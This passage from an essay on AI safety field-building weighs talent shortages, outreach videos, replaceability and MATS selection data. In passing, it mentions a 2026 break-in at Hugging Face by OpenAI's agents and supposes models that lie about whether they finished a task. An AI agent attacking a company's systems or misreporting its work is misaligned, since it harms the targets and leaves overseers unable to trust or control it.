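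People disagree about how much of this shortage employers create themselves. Zurek argued that almost no groups outside AI safety have experienced field-builders whom an employer could approach. Readers were astonished, and one pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation with chapters in every state and around four million members, and to decades of organising by labour, health and religious movements. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find. A stronger argument for hiring insiders came from an experienced hiring manager in a separate discussion. He preferred a former MATS fellow to a professional manager from a technology company, because he could teach a researcher to manage people but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. That reasoning fits a research team well but applies much less to running a conference or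 a payroll.

Policy jobs in Washington or Brussels usually require living there, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Employers told Teichman that many technically strong candidates don't know how agencies, legislatures and regulation work. People learn much of this only by working in government. Zurek counts 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy work, at least a few of which took fewer people than they could. Zurek thinks employers particularly want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy skills, but is less sure about policy than about anything else in the review, because policy organisations publish so little about whom they need.

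Security is short of people too. AI companies asked for information security skills in nearly half of their vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, according to an analysis that Zurek cites, yet few programmes train people for this work. Grantmaking is a much smaller field, with perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide. Some foundations have expanded quickly. Longview, for example, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. Zurek suspects that growing much faster would lower the quality of their decisions, though no foundation has said so.

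Funders and field-builders have started to respond. The first Generator cohort had 27 residents, who worked in Berkeley over the summer of 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes their projects, including an eight-day course that two of them organised in Washington for 15 technical people considering policy. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, partly to expand beyond research training, and Kairos plans to grow from three staff in January 2026 to 18 by the end of the year. One reader warned that Kairos was taking on many new directions at once. These programmes still have far fewer places than the 2,000 in research, so they could probably use more good applicants than they now receive, but they too could fill up quickly.

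### What AI tools do to junior jobs

Many of the people Teichman interviewed expected AI to change whom they hire. Experienced engineers were getting much more out of AI coding tools than beginners, because they could recognise a badly designed program and tell the tool how to fix it. Beginners often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good judgement about which research to do.

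Most technical employers Teichman spoke to still wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an established problem. Most also thought that people who create new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. Such predictions are only partly useful for planning a career. When a reader asked how well an earlier MATS report from 2024 had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked, though he thought its broad categories still worked.

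Kairos, by contrast, now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, since more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs to start at once. However, Kairos relies partly on such results to fund its work, and the estimate covers only its best participants, perhaps the top tenth at SPAR. Employers may be taking exceptional beginners sooner while having less and less use for ordinary ones.

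### Who there is room for

A new graduate who wants to do technical research therefore faces the most competition. They can find a place on a course and perhaps in a part-time project, but the next stage has too few places with good mentors, and after that too few employers can supervise beginners. The best graduates still get through, and a fellowship with empty places would readily accept them. Sending a thousand more people who are interested and capable but not exceptional would mostly increase competition for the same places. Kairos and Constellation already think that additional researchers outside the top 10% bring smaller returns than they used to.

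The field has more room for people who could supervise researchers, secure an AI company's computers, run an organisation or work inside government. Zurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so the job might suit people who have managed difficult technical work elsewhere. Each research manager or head of operations may also allow the field to take on several more juniors, so recruiting one could increase its capacity more than another round of places for beginners would.

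Student groups rarely reach experienced professionals, but a video might. Suppose Maya manages operations for a group of hospitals and becomes worried about AI after watching a video. She can take a BlueDot course in the evenings without taking anyone else's place, provided her group has a facilitator. A workshop could then introduce her to employers. Two Generator residents planned a three-day workshop of this kind for experienced professionals in September 2026, with advice on career-change grants.

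Maya might still struggle to convince an employer that her experience counts. A public health worker with more than 20 years of experience, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the work. She replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information and too few resources.

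## What one more applicant changes

80,000 Hours used to explain replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If someone else would have taken the job and done most of the same operations, the surgeon made much less difference than saving 100 lives. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) still calls this a good argument but gives it less weight than before. One reason is that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often has no suitable substitute, so nobody does the work.

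The fourth premise of the case for outreach, that it brings in counterfactual recruits, raises the same problem. Even if Hannah would never have come into AI safety without the AI 2027 video, her fellowship place might otherwise have gone to somebody else, so the video could change her career but add very little to the field.

### A formula for one applicant

The value of one extra applicant is

p × c × (R − D + A)

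where p is the probability that the applicant ends up working in the field, c is the share of that work that the outreach caused, and R is the value of the work. D is the value of what the displaced person would have done in the same place, and A is the value of what that person does instead.

The share c accounts for whether recruits would have come without the video and, if so, how much later. Suppose a group of viewers all enter the field and stay for ten years. Without the video, 20% of them would never have come, 50% would have come two years later and 30% would have come just as soon. The first group counts in full, the second counts for a fifth because the video added two of their ten years, and the third counts for nothing, so c is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.3. This calculation treats every year as equally valuable. Someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers by 2028 would count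 the two early years for much more than a fifth.

D and A can matter more than everything else in the formula. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of entering the field, c is 0.3, and the recruit would do ten years' worth of an average researcher's work. If the recruit fills a place that would otherwise have stayed empty, D and A are both zero and the extra applicant is worth 0.3 years of research. If the recruit displaces someone who would have done nine years' worth of work and who leaves the field, the value drops to 0.03 years, or about 11 days. If the displaced person finds another way in and does six years' worth of work, the value is 0.21 years.

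The displaced person may in turn take a place from somebody else. *Replaceability with differing priorities* calls this a displacement chain and adds a term to the sum for each person who moves. Positions further along the chain are likely to be less important, since people take the ones they want most first. A long chain may therefore end with a small gain, even if the last person fills a position that would have stayed empty.

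### When there is room for everyone

Some parts of the pipeline have unfilled places, such as online courses and certain operations jobs. A funder who expects recruits to go there can set D and A to zero and calculate how many counterfactual recruits a video must bring in to justify its cost.

The AI 2027 video cost about $160,000 and got 8.9 million views. If a funder would pay $40,000 for a counterfactual recruit, the video needs to produce four to justify its cost, or one for every 2.2 million views. The $40,000 is an assumption, and doubling it would halve the number of recruits needed.

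| Price per counterfactual recruit | Recruits needed, AI 2027 | Views per recruit | Recruits needed, MechaHitler | Views per recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 16 | 556,000 | 17.4 | 155,000 |
| $40,000 | 4 | 2.2 million | 4.4 | 621,000 |
| $100,000 | 1.6 | 5.6 million | 1.7 | 1.6 million |
| $200,000 | 0.8 | 11.1 million | 0.9 | 3.1 million |

These targets are modest. The crude estimate for Rob Miles's own channel was one person entering the field for every 120,000 views, including people who might have entered anyway. At that rate, the AI 2027 video would bring in 74 people, and it would break even at $40,000 if it made the difference for only one in 18 of them. But if that rate is ten times too high, the video would bring in about seven people and would have to make the difference for more than half of them to break even.

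Hannah also still needs training, and a place at MATS costs about $30,000 before housing, travel and staff. If the funder's $40,000 has to pay for that place too, only about $10,000 remains for finding her, and the video needs 16 recruits to justify its cost. Comparing the cost of a video with the value of a fully trained researcher leaves out the cost of training, which makes almost any video look good.

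Displacement raises the target again. If 70% of each recruit's value is lost because they take places from other suitable people, the video needs 13 recruits at $40,000 each, or one for every 670,000 views. Thirteen people are far too few to notice among the 6,000 who applied to a single round of SPAR, so application numbers could not show whether the video had met the target, even if the result were several times above or below it.

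### When every place is taken

An extra applicant helps a fellowship that fills all its places only by giving it more people to choose from. The fellowship may then choose better fellows, but the number of fellows stays the same.

The size of that gain depends on how much applicants differ. If their ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights fairly well, about 16% of applicants are more than one standard deviation above average, and about 2% are more than two above.

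MATS made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants for Summer 2026, or 5.72%. If ability follows a bell curve and selection were perfect, these would be the applicants more than 1.58 standard deviations above average. Their average ability would be the height of the curve at that cutoff divided by the share of applicants above it, 0.1147 ÷ 0.0572, or 2.01 standard deviations above the average applicant.

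If the number of applicants doubled to 4,406, MATS would choose 2.86% of them and the cutoff would rise to 1.90. The average of those chosen would be 0.0654 ÷ 0.0286, or 2.29. Doubling the pool would therefore improve the average fellow by 0.28 standard deviations.

No selection process is perfect, though. If applicants' scores correlate with their true ability at 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, each average must be multiplied by 0.4. The average fellow's ability then rises from 0.80 to 0.91, a gain of only 0.11. More than 2,000 extra people would have applied, and reviewers would have had to read their applications. At five hours per application, the applicants alone would have put in more than five years of full-time work.

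The gain is small partly because most of the people a fellowship narrowly rejects are about as good as those it narrowly accepts. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes an organisation that was hiring ten people at once and found the last choices hard. In one of the article's simulations, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Any newcomer who gets into MATS displaces whoever would have taken the last of its 126 places, so the swap is worthwhile if the newcomer is brilliant but changes almost nothing if they only just qualify. In the doubled pool with perfect selection, 63 newcomers averaging 2.29 would replace 63 people averaging 1.73.

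### How well fellowships can choose

The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption, but it can be compared with some evidence from MATS. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well the information in fellows' applications predicted the ratings their mentors later gave them, using three cohorts. The application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. At those values, doubling the pool would improve the average fellow by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations.

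These correlations could be too high or too low. The analysts fitted each formula to the same 55 to 67 fellows they tested it on, which makes it look more accurate than it would be for new applicants. But they had ratings only for people MATS had accepted. If applications are good at identifying hopeless candidates, the data can't show it, because no mentor rated those candidates.

A fellowship can also select strongly for something that doesn't matter. MATS used to give applicants a standard coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in three cohorts, applicants who passed the mentors' bar outscored those who didn't in 70% to 78% of comparisons. But the scores had almost no relation to how mentors rated the fellows' work, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Even a useful test would show some of this weakness, since a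 poor coder who got in probably had other strengths. But if the test was as uninformative as it looks, some people lost their places to better test-takers who were no better at research.

Such a test would have helped an applicant like Hannah, who has years of programming experience. MATS was already moving away from it in Summer 2026, and the analysis recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

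### When the new applicants are weaker

Doubling the pool has these effects only if the new applicants are as good as the old ones. People who apply because of a mass-market video may be weaker on average, as MATS expected when it first advertised more widely. The table shows how the average ability of those chosen would change if the pool doubled but the new applicants were weaker.

| Average ability of new applicants | Perfect selection | Scores correlated with ability at 0.4 |
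|---|---|---|
| Same as existing applicants | +0.28 | +0.11 |
| 0.25 standard deviations lower | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 standard deviations lower | +0.10 | −0.09 |

With perfect selection, weaker applicants do no harm, because the fellowship takes the few excellent ones and rejects the rest. When selection is imperfect, some people in any large group look better on their applications than they are, and they make up a larger share of the high scorers in a weaker group. At a correlation of 0.4, newcomers who are a quarter of a standard deviation weaker leave the fellowship no better off, and newcomers weaker than that lower the quality of its fellows. The calculation assumes that reviewers use the same cutoff for everyone. They could avoid the loss by setting a higher cutoff for people from a weaker source, but that would mean treating Hannah worse than an equally good applicant who had heard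 about MATS from a friend.

Newcomers may also be better than the people who apply now. 80,000 Hours had often found that the best candidates needed strong encouragement, because they were busy with other projects or underestimated themselves. An experienced manager like Maya fits that description much better than a student who applies for everything. 80,000 Hours also considered the opposite possibility, that the most suitable people apply early and those who need persuading are right to hesitate.

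In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with doctorates falls from 28% to 8% in one round, Summer 2026, while applications rise from 1,296 to 2,210. The drop could mean that the new applicants had much less research training, or it could reflect missing data, since the education levels listed for Summer 2026 add up to only 75% and the missing quarter may include many of the doctorates.

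### If a few people are far better than the rest

Researchers' productivity may not follow a normal distribution. Height roughly does, and no adult is ten times as tall as another, but some academics have thousands of times as many citations as others. If productivity in AI safety research is similarly unequal, choosing from a larger pool is worth much more than a normal distribution would imply.

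80,000 Hours simulated this with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve and productivity has a long tail of exceptional people. The gap between the best and second-best applicants grew as more people applied. A larger pool contains more people who might nearly match the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone extraordinary, and the second effect was stronger. With a normal distribution, the gap shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations.

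Suppose that, in the MATS round, each standard deviation of underlying ability multiplies a person's productivity by 2.7. Doubling the number of applicants would then raise the average productivity of those chosen by about 30% if selection were perfect, or about 12% if selection scores had a 0.4 correlation with underlying ability. A 12% improvement across 126 fellows is worth about as much as 15 extra fellows, and it requires no extra mentors. The value to a funder of sending more applicants to a full fellowship therefore depends heavily on how much researchers differ in productivity.

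80,000 Hours didn't know which distribution was right. It had seen evidence that performance is normally distributed even in some complex jobs, such as medicine, but suspected that performance differs more in academic research. It also warned that citations probably exaggerate those differences.

Employers seem to value their first-choice candidate much more than their second. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which covered organisations that support effective altruism, the median respondent put the difference in value at $50,000 for a junior job and $225,000 for a senior one. However, very few people took part, and they were comparing someone they had hired with someone they had never seen do the job.

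Mentor ratings at MATS are a rough check on whether more applicants have led to better fellows. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings out of 10 of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the sixth (summer 2024) to ninth (winter 2026) cohorts. Between the seventh and eighth cohorts, applications rose by 66% and the average rating fell slightly. This is only weak evidence against outreach, because the number of rated fellows also rose, from 76 to 106. The fellowship was therefore hardly more selective than before, and the calculation above would predict an improvement of only about 0.03 standard deviations. Mentors may also grade fellows against one another, which would keep the average steady even if fellows' ability changed.

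MATS concludes that the quality of its fellows is probably limited more by the applicant pool than by how it scores applications. If so, outreach could raise that quality, but it would have to find better applicants, because more of the same kind would make little difference.

### What happens to people who lose their places

How much harm displacement does depends on what the displaced people do next. Nobody seems to have tracked applicants whom a fellowship turned away, but MATS asked people it had accepted what they might otherwise have done in the winter of 2023–24. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 24% said they might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, while 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something unrelated. Without MATS, the first group's research would have been slower or worse, but it would have continued. The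 second group might have left the field for good.

Rejected applicants can also try again. In Summer 2026, people who had applied to MATS before did much better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them got through the early stages. Among those who reached the final stage for empirical research, MATS reports that mentors ranked 26% of returning applicants and 15% of first-time ones. If the person Hannah displaced gets in six months later, the field has lost six months of that person's work rather than a whole career.

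But most applicants don't seem to reapply so soon. MATS received 4,812 completed applications over the previous four rounds and 567 from returning applicants in Summer 2026, roughly one for every eight earlier applications. Some of the others had already got in or found a place elsewhere, and others presumably gave up, but the figures don't separate these groups.

Fellowships can reduce this loss with little effort. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that rejection emails should tell applicants if they met the standard and missed out only because there were too few places. The emails should also say that these applicants are promising candidates for the next round and list similar programmes that are still open. Without that information, a person who finished 127th out of 2,203 may reasonably conclude that they aren't good enough.

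### What fellows say their fellowships did

If MATS makes a large difference to the people it accepts, someone who is displaced by another applicant loses a lot. A good fellowship therefore makes each recruit more valuable but also makes displacement worse.

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. Only 46% of alumni replied, so if none of the others had stayed in the field, the share among all alumni would be 36%. The share is very unlikely to be that low, since MATS later reported that 80% of all its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety.

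Those figures show where alumni ended up, but some of the survey's other questions came closer to measuring what MATS had changed. About 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, and 78%, presumably of those who had published something, said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" could mean anything from a 5% chance to an even one, so this result is too vague to put a number on c. The answers about timing were more precise, with 14% saying MATS brought publication forward by one to six months and 10% by more than six months.

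Founders made some of the strongest claims. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn started after attending MATS, would not exist without the programme. If that is right, a single fellow accounts for a large part of what MATS achieved with its early cohorts, and a funder can learn little from an average across 72 people about what to expect from the next fellow.

A few alumni thought MATS had made some things worse. One would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job. Another said MATS was why they seemed to be heading for technical research, and was less than 70% confident that this was good. A third came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. These people are easy to overlook in a count of careers changed, which would include the second as a success.

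In the 2025 survey of 123 alumni, the most common benefits were better skills, a stronger CV and professional connections. 21 people named a reference from their mentor, and 13 named one-to-one support from staff. In its summary of these results, MATS says that connections and credentials dominated and skills came up less often, but better skills was the most common single answer.

Skills and credentials affect other people differently. If MATS makes Hannah a better researcher, the field gets better research, but if it gives her a stronger CV and she uses it to win a job that 40 other qualified people wanted, much of her gain is somebody else's loss. The CV, connections and references together have 75 mentions, compared with 45 for skills and staff support. That doesn't mean most of the benefit comes at other people's expense, since a reference can also help an employer avoid a bad choice,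 and connections often lead to joint research. But alumni can sincerely say that MATS transformed their careers even if it added much less to the field.

The 2025 survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The survey's employment figures are also hard to trust. In a table covering 106 of the respondents, about 101 appear to work at AI safety organisations and about 86 at leading AI companies, so at least 81 would be in both groups. MATS's summary gives a lower figure for safety organisations, between 50% and a little over 80% depending on the cohort.

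The publication figures are more reliable. About 74% of respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts reported a publication. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker that doesn't depend on survey responses, and 76% of the alumni it lists from those cohorts had published. On this measure, at least, the respondents don't look unusually successful.

Neither survey has a comparison group, but MATS could use its own records to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, such as the 63 on the Summer 2026 waiting list. If 80% of the fellows and 70% of the waiting list are working on AI safety in two years, MATS will have caused far fewer careers than one would infer from its alumni figures. The comparison would also show what displaced applicants do, which is the largest unknown in the formula. A single round is probably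 too small to give a clear answer, but several rounds combined might be enough.

### Counting years of research

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco, made an early attempt to put all of this into one number. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

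Other work counts for more or less than this. For each participant, the model calculates

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) q(t) d(t) k(t) dt

over the next 60 years. Here s is the weight for the person's role and a is their ability. At time t, h is the amount of research they do, r is its relevance, q is their productivity compared with its peak, d is a discount for work that comes later, and k is the probability that they are still in AI. The center did the calculation once with the programme and once without it, subtracted the second result from the first and divided by the cost.

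In the simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers whose work has no relevance to safety. Each has a 1% chance of switching to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. With no discounting, that makes 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in total, or 600 for every $1 million.

The center then applied the full model to three real events. The best result by far came from a social gathering at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 QARYs, or about $35 per QARY. Paying a talented scientist to do safety research cost about $6,000 per QARY in the same model.

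The estimate that the social was 170 times as cost-effective as hiring a scientist deserves some suspicion. It depends on the assumption that the people who came would do very slightly more safety-relevant research for many years afterwards, not that anybody changed careers. The model multiplies that small shift by a large number of researchers, with each professor counting as ten scientists. If the true shift was half as large, the benefit falls to 75 QARYs, and if there was no shift, it falls to zero. The center estimated relevance by asking practitioners what they believed and then adjusting the answers for consistency. It said that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important number and that future studies should compare participants with a control group.

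The role weights would matter just as much for a video. A research engineer counts as a tenth of a scientist. Four recruits who become scientists and each spend ten years on adversarial robustness would add 40 QARYs before discounting, or 250 per $1 million for the AI 2027 video. If all four become engineers, like Hannah, the figure is 25 per $1 million. The center gives a head of operations no weight, so Maya could help ten researchers do better work and add nothing to the total.

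The formula also doesn't account for people whom participants displace. This matters little when the model is used for a conference social, since the researchers there already have jobs. If it were used for students competing for fellowship places, it would leave out one of the main reasons to doubt the benefit.

Even so, the method has an advantage over counting alumni because it requires a funder to write down their guess about what would have happened without the programme, so that other people can argue with it.

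### Whether the news now does the recruiting

If events in AI are already leading people to apply for fellowships, more of the people a video recruits would have applied anyway. MATS received 1,184 applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, increases of 23% and then 52%. Winter rounds are smaller but grew at a similar rate, from 878 to 1,296 in a year. Repeat applicants don't explain all of the growth, since 1,633 people applied for the first time in summer 2026, more than the total number of applicants in any of the previous four rounds.

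The most dramatic news of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, can't explain the increase at MATS. MATS (2026) had finished its analysis of the Summer 2026 round by 10 May, two months before the break-in. The AI 2027 and MechaHitler videos came out in July and October 2025, early enough to have had some influence, but so did a lot of other AI news. The summer round was also the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally, which may have changed how many people completed them.

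The evidence for SPAR is more direct, because many applicants in its recent surge named AI news as the reason for their interest. Some may also have needed a video before they took the news seriously. But a funder can no longer assume that a software engineer who now worries about AI risk would have kept ignoring it without paid outreach.

Application totals probably exaggerate how many more people are interested. One reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that employers now have to sort through growing numbers of applications, including some prepared with AI. If an application that used to take a weekend now takes an hour, the same person may apply to five programmes instead of one.

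News could also make some outreach more useful. Someone who reads that AI agents have attacked a company may be frightened without knowing that there are jobs in preventing such attacks. A video that explains those jobs could get more of these people to apply, which raises p even as the news lowers c for videos that only warn about the danger. Such a video would help most with someone like Maya, who has probably seen the same headlines and has no reason to think that an AI safety organisation needs a hospital manager.

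## Whether more entrants make AI safer

Suppose Maya takes an operations job that would otherwise have stayed empty, and that she would never have applied without the video. The first four premises then hold, but the funder gains nothing unless her work, or the work she makes possible, reduces risk. People in the field have argued about this fifth premise for years, partly because some think earlier recruitment made things worse.

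### Dilution

In 2022 an influential memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, recalls the memo in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) and disagrees with it. Early in 2023 Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, decided to close a Berkeley office it had opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk. The staff messages in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) give several reasons, including that much alignment research looked suspiciously like research that makes AI more powerful, and that many people found it hard to think clearly in the social environment around the field.

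In 2023, MATS responded to these worries, including the concern that newcomers would be naive or would simply adopt their mentors' opinions. One month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to write a plan explaining which threat their project addressed, how it would help and what they would finish by when. MATS told fellows to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them ("download but don't defer"), and tried to house people from different research groups together. It also selected for background. Everyone had to know about as much as an introductory alignment course teaches, and the median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject.

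These measures protect standards inside MATS. They don't reach someone who watches a video, joins a local discussion group and starts posting on forums.

MATS also argued for growing faster. Some research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the last, and a small, careful group may do that best. The field has time to work this way if powerful AI is decades away, but if it is a few years away, the field has to try many approaches at once, which takes more people. Kidd considers what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. The field would have to grow by 33% to 78% a year, but he says the number of researchers MATS puts to work is growing by only 25% a year. At that rate, the field would be six times as large after eight years.

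Growth can increase the total amount of useful work even if average quality falls. Suppose 1,000 researchers each do one unit of useful work a year and 500 newcomers each do 0.3. The average falls to 0.77, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,150. The newcomers could still do harm by making everyone else less productive. In this example, a 15% fall in the existing researchers' output would cancel out the newcomers' contribution.

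Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks something like this happens. Kidd had argued that programmes could keep their standards high and forums could moderate more strictly. Habryka replied that the people a field attracts and then filters out often feel entitled to its resources. Some learn to look like good candidates, and others press for lower standards, so it gets harder to tell who is good. He gave the example of elite universities, which face pressure to admit weaker students and inflate grades. Another reader was more worried that newcomers, who normally learn from people already in the field, would learn mostly from one another if too many arrived at once.

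Kidd said MATS had raised its bar with every programme and felt little pressure from people it turned away, though he said that pressure might come later. Habryka thought it was obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of the programme half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal coding test scores had all consistently risen.

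Neither view has strong evidence. CodeSignal scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings of fellows' work, and those ratings averaged about the same in summer 2025 as in summer 2024. Habryka was relying on his own impressions. Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth. This person had met a few fellows in the eighth who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, although most fellows were very concerned about it.

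Kidd and Habryka also want different things from a recruit. Kidd agrees that more mentors now look mainly for people who can carry out machine-learning research, and he welcomes this. Habryka cares little about extra machine-learning skill and would worry about recruiting anyone who doesn't care deeply about the risk. By his standard, a larger intake will almost inevitably look worse, because only the early cohorts could draw on people who had been thinking about AI safety for years. Recruits from a video will usually be even newer to the subject. The former participant suggested giving applicants a short test without internet access, with questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. Hannah could prepare for the test in a few weeks, and it would screen out people who only want to improve their CV.

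Others think the field is already too narrow. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), published in Transformer, which covers AI, argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), expects a popular movement to do more harm than good, though he worries more about politics than research standards.

### Recruits who end up building AI

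One of Kidd's readers spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, to recruit at workshops. The reader's clearest effect was on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided by the end to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) at OpenAI, and has stayed there. The reader still guesses that the workshops did some good overall, but warns that changing someone's career after a short conversation is a large bet made with very little information. Someone who makes a video has even less information, because they don't talk to the viewers.

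There are several estimates of how often this happens. MATS listed three alumni in its 2024 survey as working on capabilities, but two replied too late for the published statistics, so the published figure is one out of 72. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The third was helping to build start-ups meant to improve AI safety, so this person may not belong on the list. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, by Christopher Clay, covers people from nine fellowships. Clay used AI tools and his own judgement to classify their jobs, and regards the results as a rough guide.

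| Group | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 72 MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 | Capabilities work | 1.4% |
| All MATS alumni, Kidd's estimate | Capabilities work at leading AI companies | about 2% |
| 647 people from nine fellowships, Clay's estimate | Jobs at leading AI companies outside explicit safety teams | 4.5% |
| MATS alumni, later career data | Capabilities roles | about 10% |

The last figure, 10%, is a calculation from two MATS figures. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and it has reported eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role, so I divided 80% by eight. The 10% may include people who improve AI products at ordinary companies, whom Kidd's 2% excludes. Clay's figure probably includes some people who do neither safety nor capabilities work.

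There is less information about people who only take a course. For its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, BlueDot Impact looked up the 342 people it had offered a place and searched for signs of work motivated by AI safety. Only 18 had been doing such work when the course began. This kind of search can show how many people have since joined the field, but it would group someone who now trains models at an AI company with someone who works at a bank.

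If 80 of every 100 recruits work on safety and two work on capabilities, recruitment does net harm only if each capabilities researcher does more than 40 times as much harm as each safety researcher does good. If ten work on capabilities, that threshold falls to eight times. In 2023 MATS guessed that one more median fellow working on safety would offset the harm from five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation. Someone at MATS has since suggested a figure closer to 100.

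The comparison with a median researcher is too generous, since a former fellow who helps pretrain Anthropic's models is doing some of the work that people in AI safety worry about most. But displacement reduces the harm recruits do as well as the good. A leading AI company can usually find another excellent engineer for its pretraining team, so the recruit may speed up that team's work only a little.

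Displacement is a less convincing defence for founders. One reader of Bergal's post pointed out that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously. If those efforts deserve the blame, the reader argued, they have probably done much more harm than good. Bergal replied that they should then also get credit for the whole movement to prevent catastrophe. She thinks that without it, AI would have arrived only slightly later and people would have been much less prepared. She also expects recruitment to speed up AI much less from now on, because so many other people and so much other money have entered the industry.

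Bergal is probably right about the next thousand recruits. But a few founders could outweigh everyone else, and we can infer little about them from a 2% average. Kidd knows of about 150 organisations that promote AI safety and only two start-ups from the same community, Mechanize and Calaveras, that make training environments or data to improve AI models. Habryka expects many more such start-ups because the business has only recently become very profitable.

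MATS tried to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI. It advertised through channels that people in AI safety already used, asked applicants to engage with difficult questions about risk and paid much less than an industry internship. A mass-market video removes the filter that those channels provided. When MATS decided to advertise through Rob Miles, it reasoned that the advertisement would add little to the hype because AI was already so prominent. It kept selecting for people who wanted to reduce the risk, because otherwise the chance to work with scientists from the leading companies would attract applicants who cared only about that access.

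### Safety jobs at AI companies

Far more MATS alumni take safety jobs at companies than take capabilities jobs. Kidd estimates that 22% of all alumni work on safety for for-profit employers, including the leading AI companies.

The case for these jobs is that the companies will build powerful AI whether or not careful people work there. Safety staff can train models to lie less, look for hidden bad behaviour before release and monitor the models afterwards. One of Kidd's readers thinks there is a better than even chance that doing this ordinary work well would be enough to produce AI systems that are more competent than people and can be trusted to help make their successors safe. Well-behaved models also make a dangerous one easier to notice, because an alarm for lying is useless if every model lies about whether it finished a task. Kidd thinks safety work at Anthropic has some value and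 would like more people to do it.

Habryka thinks these jobs have set the field back by pressuring many researchers to understate how difficult and dangerous the situation is. He also doubts that the work achieves much, and says that Kimi K2, a model from a Chinese company much less known for safety, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives some support to his claim about pressure, reporting that around 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts.

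Another reader of Kidd's post doubted that charity should pay to train people for some of the richest employers in the world. The objection is hard to answer even for someone who thinks the jobs are useful. If Anthropic would have trained Hannah at its own expense, the donor has saved Anthropic money. The donor achieves more if Hannah had no other way into the field, or if she goes to an employer that can't afford to train anyone, such as a small nonprofit that tests the companies' models.

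### Time lost to applications

Outreach also takes time from people who apply and never get in. In the Summer 2026 round at MATS, 2,077 applicants received no offer, of whom about 393 had reached an interview or a work test. One applicant to the Summer 2024 cohort logged 31 hours in total, but had nine interviews in a single week and thought most people spent less time. If the first form, which asks about background, experience and motivation, takes one to two hours, and the 393 each spent between five and 29 hours on the later stages, the unsuccessful applicants spent between 4,000 and 15,600 hours in total, or two to eight years of full-time work. That excludes the time spent on written answers by people whom no mentor invited to a later stage.

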